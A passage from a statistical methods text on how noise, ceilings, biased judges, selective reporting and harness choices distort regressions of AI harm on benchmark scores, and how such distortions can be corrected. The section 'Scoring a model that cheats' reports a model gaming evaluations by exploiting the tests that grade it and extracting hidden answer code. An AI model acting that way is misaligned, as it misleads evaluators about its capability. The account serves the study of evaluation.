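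The effect on the slope depends on how the analyst picks the frontier models. Picking them by developer or release date narrows the spread of X without changing the noise, which lowers λ as in the table. Picking every model that scores above 65 leaves the slope at 0.64 in the running example if capability and noise are normally distributed, because the average harm at each observed score is the same whether or not lower-scoring models are in the sample. The estimate is less certain, though, because it uses fewer models.

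True scores can't be observed, so their variance has to be estimated from the variance of observed scores. Stanford AIMS Lab subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variance, because noise makes models look more different than they are. If ten models' observed scores have a variance of 34 and the model-specific error variance is 25, the estimated variance of true scores is 9 and λ is 9/34, or 0.26. This estimate is very rough because it uses only ten models. The 95% interval for the variance of observed scores runs from 16 to 113, which allows any λ from 0 to 0.78.

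Reliability can also vary within the group, which a single λ doesn't show. Stanford AIMS Lab calculates reliability at each level of ability, measured in log-odds of success. The standard error of a model's estimated ability is 0.32 units on 40 items it solves half the time, and 0.73 units on 40 items it solves 95% of the time. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1 unit, reliability is 0.90 in the first case and 0.47 in the second. A benchmark that separates last year's models well may therefore be nearly useless for separating the newest ones.

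### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, publishes scores with confidence intervals for many models. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The table gives six of these estimates. Because horizons range from minutes to hours, the last column uses natural logarithms. A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is ln(upper limit / lower limit) / 3.92.

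| Model | Time horizon in minutes | 95% interval | Standard error of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 | 58–170 | 0.27 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 | 0.37 |

Across all six models, the log horizons have a variance of 2.59 and an average squared standard error of 0.107, so λ = 1 − 0.107/2.59 = 0.96. An analyst who regressed harm on these log horizons would underestimate the slope by only 4%. Without the one older model, the variance across the remaining five, all from 2025, falls to 0.427 while the average squared standard error barely changes, at 0.100, so λ falls to 0.77 and the underestimate grows to 23%.

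The figure of 0.77 is too low because it assumes that all the error is model-specific, although the models attempted the same tasks. METR (2026) explained in March that it calculates the intervals separately for each model by resampling task families, tasks and attempts. The intervals therefore include error from the choice of tasks, much of which all the models share. In a post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" because performance is correlated. If the standard error of a difference between two models equalled that of a single horizon, half the error variance would be shared, and λ would be 0.88 for the 2025 models and 0.98 for all six.

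Five models are also too few to estimate the spread well. If they were random draws from a bell curve, the interval around 0.77 would run from about 0.35 to 0.97. The contrast between the two groups is more trustworthy than either number, because a range of 3.5 minutes to more than five hours is much larger than errors of this size.

METR's change of harness gives a separate estimate of the model-specific error. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new harnesses. Horizons were on average 7% longer under the old harness, a common shift that would not affect a slope. The remaining differences varied by model. With the new harness, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. After removing the common shift, half the variance of the log differences is 0.036, about a third of the error variance in the published intervals.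 This figure includes run noise and each model's sensitivity to the harness, but not error from the choice of tasks. METR's own tests found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old harness, while the other three models showed no clear difference.

The selection of tasks can also favour one model. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, most models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Removing a handful of machine-learning research tasks caused nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at that kind of problem.

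### Errors that stretch the scale

A single source of error can shift models' scores by different amounts. When METR enlarged its task suite, the time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gap between them grew by 27% on the log scale, so a line drawn through the two models using the same harm data would have a 21% lower slope. This isn't a problem if the analyst rescores every model and refits the line, but entering a new horizon into a curve fitted to the old ones would be a mistake.

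The January figures contain an error of this type. METR's fitting procedure included a penalty that made each model's success curve too shallow, which lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. METR removed the penalty in March, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. The range from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is so wide that a 20% cut at the top shortens it by only about 5% on a log scale, which hardly changes the λ of 0.96.

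Errors in task lengths may matter more, and the published intervals leave them out. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and it estimated the length of the rest. It thinks about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Many of the tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than estimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough guess is that frontier models' horizons should be about 30% lower, though it cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

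Measurement error has little effect on METR's best-known result, the rate at which horizons have grown over time. That analysis uses release date to predict the horizon, and noise in the outcome does not flatten the slope. METR reports that adding random noise to the human completion times barely changed the trend. Using the same horizons to predict harm would require more care, especially in a regression limited to recent models.

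### Four thousand models on a leaderboard

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed scores on six benchmarks for more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. They split the variance in these scores by benchmark, model architecture, contributor and how the contributor had tuned the model for use.

The largest component, 43%, was the difference in average difficulty between benchmarks. This difference is the same for all the models, so it doesn't affect a regression across them. Contributors accounted for about 9%, more than architecture (4%) or tuning category (2%). Hardy and colleagues point out that the contributor component is noise only for someone who wants to isolate the effect of architecture. If one team's training data make its models better at a task, a risk analyst should count the improvement as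 capability.

Their variance components give a rough estimate of λ if X means general ability across benchmarks like these six. Differences between groups of models that hold on every benchmark make up 27.2% of the total variance. Another 29.8% comes from the residual and from groups doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. For a single benchmark, λ is 27.2/(27.2 + 29.8) = 0.48. For the average of all six, the 29.8% is divided by six, which raises λ to 0.85. Both estimates are probably too low because the decomposition has no term for individual models, so lasting differences between models in the same group are counted in the residual.

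Hardy and colleagues also report "reliabilities" of 0.53 and 0.97 for the relationship between model size and performance. These measure how stable the slope is across contributors and other groupings, not λ. The noisy scores in those regressions are the outcome rather than the predictor.

When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by an estimated general ability, the top of the leaderboard changed far more than the rest. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. Such changes are likely when models' true abilities fall within a narrow range, but random noise probably can't explain all of them. If both rankings came from bell curves with that correlation, nearly half of the top 1% would have stayed there. In the bottom 1%, 64% did stay. The new ranking also measures something slightly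 different, since it gives a model less credit for excelling at one benchmark. Some of the displaced models may have ranked highly before because of tuning for particular benchmarks.

Many of the thousands of entries are modified or merged versions of a few base models, as Hardy and colleagues warn, so they aren't independent. An analyst who treats them as independent would be too confident about the spread of capability and about any slope fitted to it.

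Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), builds measurement error into a model of the same leaderboard. Researchers who use scaling laws to predict performance from a language model's size and training often extract "capabilities" from benchmark scores as if the scores were exact. Psychologists' factor models allow for error, but when applied to language models, their main factor tends to reflect little more than size. Kearns combines the two approaches, using size to predict capability and capability to predict each score with some error. The combined model predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law model did. A risk analyst could use such capability estimates in place of single scores, although Kearns tested them against other benchmarks and not against harm.

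### Signal and noise in training experiments

Developers face a similar problem when they train small models to decide how to build a large one. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) asked which benchmarks make those small experiments reliable. They define "signal" as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and "noise" as how much one model's score varies between versions saved late in training. They divide both by the average score.

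One study used models trained on 25 different datasets to check whether small models ranked the datasets in the same order as models with a billion parameters. A benchmark's signal or noise alone did little to predict how often the rankings agreed, but the ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation in agreement across benchmarks. The study also used small models to predict the score of a model with 13 billion parameters. Noisier benchmarks had larger prediction errors, and noise explained 43% of the variation in those errors.

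The signal-to-noise ratio gives a rough estimate of λ. Among 25 draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are typically 3.9 standard deviations apart. Noise alone would produce a ratio of about 3.9, so only larger ratios show that the models differ. The table gives estimates of λ for four benchmarks, each scored in two ways. "Bits per byte" measures how improbable a model finds the correct answer, whether or not it would have given that answer.

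| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Implied λ | Ratio, bits per byte | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 9.8 | 0.84 | 35.9 | 0.99 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 0.58 | 25.1 | 0.98 |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | about 0 | 41.8 | 0.99 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | about 0 | 7.0 | 0.68 |

The usual scores on the last two benchmarks are of almost no use for comparing these models, which are too small to solve many of the problems. Switching to bits per byte, which measures how much probability a model assigns to the right answer, raised the agreement between small and larger models' rankings on MBPP from 68% to 95%. The same switch would be riskier for a dangerous-capability test, because an attacker needs a model that produces a working exploit, and a model may assign the right answer a fairly high probability without ever writing it. The implied λ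 is also too high for performance beyond these items, because every version of a model was tested on the same ones.

Averaging the scores of several late versions of each model raised agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 benchmarks. Using more questions did not always help. A subset of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher ratio than the full test and raised agreement by 2.6 percentage points. Half of the 20 subjects with the most faulty questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

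### Regressing persuasion on computing power

Political persuasion researchers have already regressed a measured effect on people against model size, a proxy for capability. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) compared messages from 24 language models of different sizes in an experiment with 25,982 participants. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns, and their advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic.

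Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults discuss political issues with a model and measured how far their opinions moved. Across 17 base models, persuasion rose by 1.59 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The regression allows for uncertainty in each model's measured persuasiveness but treats computing power as known, even though the figures for closed models are estimates. For GPT-4.5, for example, the researchers multiplied an outside estimate for GPT-4 by ten, based on remarks by industry insiders.

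Errors in estimated computing power hardly matter for the open models, since developers publish each model's size and the amount of training data. Among the open models that the researchers tuned for conversation, the slope was 1.83. Among models tuned by their developers, many of them closed, it was only 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Errors in the estimates would flatten the slope for developer-tuned models, but they are unlikely to explain the gap. λ would have to be about 0.17 to reduce 1.83 to 0.32. Given the spread of these models within each experiment, the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of about five. Hackenburg and colleagues point instead to differences in how developers tune their models. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated computing power differed by 3.5 points in persuasion.

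Those differences in tuning are a different kind of error from a bad estimate of computing power. If capability scatters around the level that computing power predicts, and the scatter is unrelated to computing power, this is Berkson error, which does not bias the slope of a fitted straight line. The differences would bias the slope if developers with more computing power also tuned their models better, or worse, for persuasion.

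Elsewhere in the same study, the researchers did allow for error in a predictor. For each of eight prompting strategies, they related average persuasion to the average number of factual claims a model made per conversation. The regression accounted for uncertainty in both averages, so that error in the claim counts would not bias the slope toward zero. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

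## Errors that are not random: selection, scoring rules, ceilings and biased judges

Random noise in scores flattens a fitted harm curve, but an error that depends on capability can also steepen it. As long as ε is unrelated to the score, the fitted slope tends to

β × cov(X, W) / var(W).

Under classical error, this is λβ, which is never steeper than the true slope. Without that assumption, the multiplier on β can be larger than 1.

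Suppose half the tasks in a test are so easy that every model solves them, and let X be the score a model would average on tasks like the other half. Its score on the whole test is then 50 + 0.5X, plus noise. The general form is

W = a + κX + U,

where a and κ (kappa) are constants and U is noise unrelated to X. The covariance of X and W is κ var(X), so the fitted slope tends to

β × κ var(X) / (κ² var(X) + var(U)).

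If the standard deviation is 10 points for true capability and 2 points for the noise, the multiplier is 0.5 × 100 / (25 + 4) = 1.72, and the running example's slope of 0.8 becomes 1.38. The slope is steeper because the easy tasks halve the distances between models' scores without changing the differences in harm. Economists call such an error mean-reverting, a term that *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) uses for errors that are negatively related to the true value.

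The table gives the multiplier for other values of κ and other amounts of noise, with the same spread of true capability.

| κ | Noise of 2 points | Noise of 5 points | Noise of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

With κ = 0.5 and noise of 5 points, the two errors cancel and the slope is right by accident.

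Like the flattened slope, the steep one still gives correct forecasts for new models from the same population that take the same test, but it gives the wrong causal effect. If a developer lowers a model's true capability by 20 points, the chance of a successful attack falls by 16 percentage points, but a slope of 1.38 predicts a fall of 28.

Repeating the test doesn't help. Repeats would show that 25/29 of the variance in scores is stable, which is a reliability of 0.86. Dividing the estimated slope of 1.38 by 0.86 gives 1.6, twice the true slope. Nutrition researchers have the same difficulty with diet questionnaires. According to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, repeated questionnaires are enough to correct for random error, but correcting for systematic error requires measuring some of the participants with a different, reference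 method. For AI, the reference could be a longer and harder test given to some of the models.

### Ceilings

A ceiling compresses only the top of the scale. If X covers harder tasks than any on the test, every model that can solve the whole test gets the same score. Rigobon and Stoker (2003), in *Censored Regressors and Expansion Bias*, prove that capping an otherwise exact predictor always makes the fitted line too steep. They split each true value into the capped value and the part above the cap. A regression on capped values omits the part above the cap. That part is above zero only for models at the cap, so it tends to rise with the capped score, and the fitted slope includes its effect.

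In simulations, the slope was 14.5% too steep when a fifth of the values were at the cap, 32% when two-fifths were, and 66% when three-fifths were. A floor has the same effect. Having a tenth of the values at the floor and a tenth at the cap biases the slope more than having a fifth at the cap.

When a test has a ceiling, the fitted slope can be too steep and still underestimate the risk from the strongest models. In the running example, suppose the test can't distinguish between models above a true capability of 58, which about a fifth of them exceed. The fitted slope rises from 0.8 to 0.92, but no model can score above 58, so the line never gives more than a 49% chance of a successful attack. For a model with a true capability of 80, the real chance is 64%.

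Adding a second predictor can reverse the bias. Rigobon and Stoker added one that had a correlation of 0.9 with the capped predictor. With a fifth of the values at the cap, the capped predictor's coefficient was about 10% too low and the other's was about 8% too high. In the same way, the coefficient on a model's release date could include part of capability's effect, even if the scores contained no noise.

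Ceilings and noise can also offset each other. Rigobon and Stoker calculate that when noise makes up 30% of the variance in scores, capping just under 40% of the values, half at each end, would cancel the flattening that the noise causes.

Many benchmarks are close to their ceilings. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) rates a benchmark as more saturated when the differences between its top models are small relative to the uncertainty in their scores. Of the 60 benchmarks in that study, 29 had high or very high saturation, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). On such a benchmark, the ceiling can make a slope fitted on the scores of all models too steep. A slope fitted only on the top models is too flat, because little besides noise separates their scores.

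### Judges that misgrade

Judges' random disagreements add noise, but a judge with steady error rates also compresses scores. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes it marks as successes, and its specificity is the share of real failures it marks as failures. The expected score is

(1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true score,

so κ = sensitivity + specificity − 1. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through a judge that passes 30% of failures and fails 10% of successes, which makes κ 0.6. A model with a true score of 20% gets 42%, and one with a true score of 90% gets 84%. The judge inflates every score below 75% and deflates every score above it.

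Rogan and Gladen published the usual correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It solves the equation for the true score:

true score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

An observed 42% becomes (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 20%. The analyst estimates sensitivity and specificity from a sample of answers that people have also graded.

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the models under test succeed more or less often than those in the human-graded sample, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same. Analysts need this property when they calibrate a judge on old models and apply it to stronger ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports tests of both methods in which the share of successes in the calibration sample varied from 30% to 70%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate had an average bias of less than 0.01, while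 the rival method's bias ranged from −0.14 to +0.14.

The corrected score's standard error grows in proportion to 1/κ, so a weak judge makes the score very uncertain. Errors in the estimated specificity matter most when successes are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how accurately GPT-5.4 decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. On 164 pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. If this judge found similarity in 5% of a large set of pairs, the corrected figure would be 2.2%, with a standard error of at least 2.1 points because only 94 of the 164 pairs were used to estimate its specificity. If it found similarity in less than 3.2%, the corrected figure would be negative, and the researchers set such results to zero.

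No correction is possible if the judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with commercial AI agents in which the judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. In that study, the judge recognised only about a fifth of the types of defect. If it had caught each defect independently with a probability of one in five, it would have missed all 23 only 0.6% of the time. Its sensitivity was probably lower for that batch, or the defects had a common cause. If a judge finds no dangerous answers in a safety evaluation, that result therefore puts no limit on the true rate until people have checked some of the answers.

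Using one calibration for many models assumes the judge makes the same kinds of error on all of them, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. A judge that misses subtle mistakes may be too generous to strong models, whose mistakes are subtler. Its specificity would then fall as the models' capability rises, and the correction would not remove that part of the error.

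The Rogan–Gladen correction also leaves random noise in place, and can make a slope less accurate because it removes only one of two errors. With κ = 0.6, a true spread of 10 points and noise of 5, the uncorrected slope is 60 / (36 + 25) = 0.98 of its true value. The correction restores the distances between models but increases the noise to 8.3 points, and the slope falls to 0.59 of its true value.

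### Publishing the best of several results

A developer who tests a model in several configurations and publishes only the best score is partly choosing good luck. Messing gives the expected gain from the best of K configurations as

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ,

where the Z's are independent draws from a standard bell curve and σ is the standard deviation of scores between configurations. The first factor is 1.16 for five configurations, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. If wording alone moves a score with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 27 wordings scores about 10 points too high on average.

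Messing chose K = 27 because 27 private variants of Meta's Llama 4 competed on Chatbot Arena before its release, and only the top scorer's result became public. On a sample with a median of 163 votes per model, the expected gain is 45 Elo points (the unit of the Arena's ratings) with human voters and 56 with one language-model judge and one prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts cuts the 56 to 32. Dividing these gains by 2.00 gives standard deviations of about 23, 28 and 16 points.

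More votes reduce the gain only when the noise comes from voting. At 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch, the gain with human voters should be 45 × √(163/3,464) = 9.8 points, which agrees with Messing's projection of 10. Messing projects a gain of 7 points for the averaged judges and 41 for the single judge, whose biases do not average out over more matches.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated a larger gain of about 100 points from only ten variants. By Messing's formula, a gain that large requires a standard deviation of 65 points between variants, more than twice the largest figure above, so the simulated variants probably differed in quality as well as luck. Choosing a variant that really is better causes no error if the developer then releases it.

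If every developer picked the best of the same number of configurations, with the same σ, all the scores would rise by the same amount and the slope would not change. But suppose developers of models with a capability of 30 test one configuration and those with a capability of 70 test 27, with a σ of 5 points for both. The strong models' scores then rise by 10 points relative to the weak models' scores, so κ is 1.25 and the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.64 before any dilution. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer might prefer to publish the lowest score, which would be too low by an amount given by the same formula.

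### Tests that miss part of a model's ability

Some harnesses prevent a model from using abilities it has, and repeating the test in the same harness produces the same shortfall. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a clear case from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record grew too long, also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it uses these same settings in its own products.

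ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, has since tested a newer OpenAI model in both kinds of harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the semi-private games in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Its best score rises to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning and summarises long conversations. The 37-point difference is nearly five times the standard error of a score on a 40-task test.

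The harness also changes how much other settings appear to matter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An analyst who used only the left column would conclude that reasoning effort greatly affects the model's ability. The scores in the right column are too close to the ceiling to confirm or refute this.

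ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. An attacker using the developer's own service would have those features, so the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a risk analyst needs.

Mixing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including its own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Those scores are 92 points apart, but the gap is 55 points when both models use the same harness. Mixed scores would place old and new models too far apart, making a harm curve fitted to them too flat.

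The shortfall also differs between models, so analysts can't correct for it by adding a constant to every score. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness, compared with 30.16% in the official one. If that figure is comparable, Opus 5's shortfall was about 70 points and Astra's 37. Harness effects are usually much smaller. Messing estimates that the part of the effect specific to each model has a standard deviation of 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, based on 17 models and six harnesses. Even so, when Messing includes variation in tasks and harnesses, the intervals don't separate any of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. The leaderboard's own intervals, which count only variation between reruns, separate four.

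### Scoring a model that cheats

Evaluators also have to decide how to score an attempt that breaks the rules. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated in its usual harness. In one task, the model hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

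| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

On a natural log scale, the first interval implies a standard error of 0.53, and the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 3.2, or six standard errors. If an analyst's harm curve rose by 3 percentage points with each doubling of the horizon, changing the scoring rule would raise the harm estimate by at least 14 points. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

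Each rule has its own bias. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. For a risk analyst studying cyber attacks, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is itself evidence of a relevant skill, although a time horizon measures that skill poorly.

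Comparing models doesn't cancel this error, because they cheat at different rates. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR says the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

Scoring rules matter for ordinary failures too. One of Messing's prompts for the MMLU test left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the resulting answers ran past the length limit. Messing excluded that prompt. Keeping it and marking the unfinished answers as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the final score's variance to 70%.

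### Errors related to the outcome

The slope formula assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to ε, the part of harm that capability doesn't explain. If one lenient judge graded both the benchmark and the human trial and favoured the same models in each, the errors in the two would rise and fall together. With W = X + U, the slope then tends to

(β var(X) + cov(U, ε)) / (var(X) + var(U)).

In the running example, if ε has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in the scores, their covariance is 0.5 × 5 × 15 = 37.5, which adds 37.5 / 125 = 0.3 to the slope. The analyst would therefore find a slope of 0.3 even if capability had no effect on harm, so a test of whether the slope is zero is no longer valid. Dividing by the reliability ratio of 0.8 raises the false slope to 0.375.

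The outcome can also cause the error. Suppose evaluators retest models that have been used in attacks, using better harnesses and more attempts, so that a model's score rises by 2 points for every 10 percentage points by which its attack success rate exceeds the average. With no other noise and no true effect of capability, the fitted slope would be 45 / 109 = 0.41. Every rerun under the same conditions would return the same inflated score, so the measured reliability would be 1 and the correction would leave the slope unchanged. Evaluators can prevent this error by finalizing every model's harness and score before anyone sees the outcomes.

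## Simulations and reanalyses: methods that correct the slope

An analyst can reverse the flattening of a harm curve if the error in the scores is classical and its size is known. In the running example, noise lowers a true slope of 0.8 to 0.64. Several methods can recover the true slope, but they need different data and fail in different ways.

### Dividing by λ

The simplest correction divides the fitted slope by the reliability ratio λ, which gives 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8. It assumes a straight harm curve and classical error, and it requires a value of λ for the models in the regression.

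The analyst has to divide the standard error by λ as well. With 100 models, the 95% interval for the slope widens from 0.36–0.92 to about 0.45–1.15. The slope and its standard error grow by the same factor, so the correction can't make an insignificant slope significant.

A medical example comes from Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*. They related blood pressure in pregnant women to creatinine, a marker of kidney function. With one reading per woman, each extra 10 mmHg of blood pressure was associated with 1.18 μmol/L more creatinine (95% interval 0.14 to 2.23). They estimated a reliability of 0.6 from four readings taken at half-hour intervals. Correcting for measurement error raised the estimate to 2.04 μmol/L (0.22 to 4.23) but did not strengthen the evidence that there is any effect.

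Analysts can easily get λ wrong by subtracting error that all the models share. In the earlier example of a 40-task test, the models share half of the error variance of 62, and the fitted slope is 0.61. An analyst who subtracts all 62 from the observed variance of 131 gets a λ of 0.52 and a "corrected" slope of 1.16, which is 45% too steep.

### Regression calibration

Regression calibration corrects the scores before the analyst fits the line. It replaces each score W by the model's expected true capability,

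average score + λ(W − average score).

In the running example, a score of 70 becomes 66 and a score of 30 becomes 34. The points move towards the centre, and the slope of the line through them rises from 0.64 to 0.8. Rosner and colleagues introduced the method to epidemiology, and *Regression analysis with categorized regression calibrated exposure* attributes its popularity mainly to its being intuitive and easy to use.

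With one predictor and equal noise in every score, the result is the same as dividing by λ. The extra step is worthwhile when some models were tested more thoroughly than others. A score of 70 becomes 68.8 if the noise on that model's test was 2.5 points, and 60 if it was 10 points.

Calibration also helps when the regression contains other predictors. Adding a release date with a correlation of 0.9 with capability lowered the capability coefficient to 0.35. Dividing this coefficient by the ordinary λ of 0.8 gives only 0.43. Calibration gives the right answer if the analyst predicts true capability from both the score and the release date, because the divisor is then 19/44, the reliability among models of the same age.

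According to the *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, leaving important covariates out of the calibration step causes bias. If the analyst calibrates against a reference test, the test's results also have to be linearly related to the ordinary scores, with the same scatter at every level. Taking logarithms often helps meet these conditions.

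The error that remains in calibrated scores is Berkson error. Models that scored 70 have true capabilities that scatter around their calibrated score of 66 with a variance of 20. This scatter biases a curve but not a straight line. On a probit curve with b = 0.1, the calibrated slope would still be about 9% too flat. For flexible curves, *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes estimating the expected value of the curve itself at each score. If the curve has an X² term, for example, a score of 70 contributes 66² + 20 = 4,376 instead of 66² = 4,356.

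The final regression treats the calibrated scores as exact, so its standard errors leave out the uncertainty in λ. Nab and Groenwold included it by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data with replacement and repeating both the calibration and the regression on each one.

### SIMEX: adding noise and extrapolating back

In SIMEX, short for simulation-extrapolation, the analyst adds noise to the scores to measure how quickly the slope falls. They first add a random number to each score, with the same variance as the existing noise, and refit the line. They repeat this about 100 times with new random numbers, average the slopes, and then do the same with larger amounts of noise. Finally, they fit a curve through these averages and extend it back to estimate the slope at zero noise.

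| Extra doses of noise | Total noise variance | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 25 | 0.64 |
| −1 (extrapolated) | 0 | 0.78 |

The last row comes from extending a quadratic curve through the other three points to minus one dose, which gives 3 × 0.640 − 3 × 0.533 + 0.457 = 0.78. This is slightly below 0.8 because the true relationship between noise and slope bends more sharply than a quadratic.

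The shortfall grows with the noise. If the noise is as large as the true spread of capability, the three slopes are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.20, and the quadratic gives 0.60 instead of 0.8. Extrapolating the reciprocals of the slopes would give exactly 0.8, because they lie on a straight line. But this works only when the harm curve is straight and the error is classical, and in that case dividing by λ is easier.

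Nab and Groenwold compared SIMEX with regression calibration on 5,000 simulated datasets per scenario. They varied the reliability from 0.05 to 0.91 and gave both methods correct information about the noise.

| | Regression calibration | SIMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Median bias | +0.8% | −19.0% |
| Median share of 95% intervals that contain the true value | 95% | 85% |
| Median squared error | 0.006 | 0.005 |

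SIMEX had a slightly smaller squared error because its estimates varied less, but its intervals missed the true value too often. In the blood pressure example, SIMEX gave 1.67 and regression calibration gave 2.04. That shortfall is about what quadratic extrapolation should produce at that reliability. The smallest simulated samples had 125 people, so these results are weak evidence about a regression on ten AI models.

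SIMEX works with almost any outcome model, since the analyst only has to refit that model to noisier data. *Regional Admixture Mapping and Structured Association Testing*, which uses a person's genetic ancestry as a predictor, recommends SIMEX where the predictor is a proportion and the size of the error therefore varies. Benchmark scores are proportions too. On a 40-task test, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points at a score of 50% but 4.7 at 90%.

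An analyst with item-level results can add noise more realistically by dropping items, which requires no assumption about the shape of the noise. Scoring every model on its own random half of the items doubles the item and run noise, and using a random third triples it. These smaller tests should give average slopes of 0.53 and 0.46, respectively. Dropping items can't correct for an error that stays the same whichever items remain, such as the effect of using one prompt.

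### The mistake of redrawing scores from their error bars

Analysts sometimes try to allow for noise by redrawing each score from its error bar, refitting the line, and averaging over many repeats. This is only the first half of SIMEX. The observed score already contains one error, and the redraw adds another. In the running example, the average slope falls from 0.64 to 0.53, further from 0.8.

Some researchers train neural networks in a similar way, adding new noise to the inputs on every pass through the data. Ting claims that this leaves the flattening unchanged, but for a straight line fitted by least squares, the formula implies that the added noise makes it worse.

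Redrawing can work, but the analyst has to draw plausible true capabilities instead of new scores. A model that scored 70 probably has a true capability near 66, so its draws should centre on 66, with a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.5 points. The average slope is still 0.64, however, because draws based only on the score contain no information about how harm varies among models with the same score.

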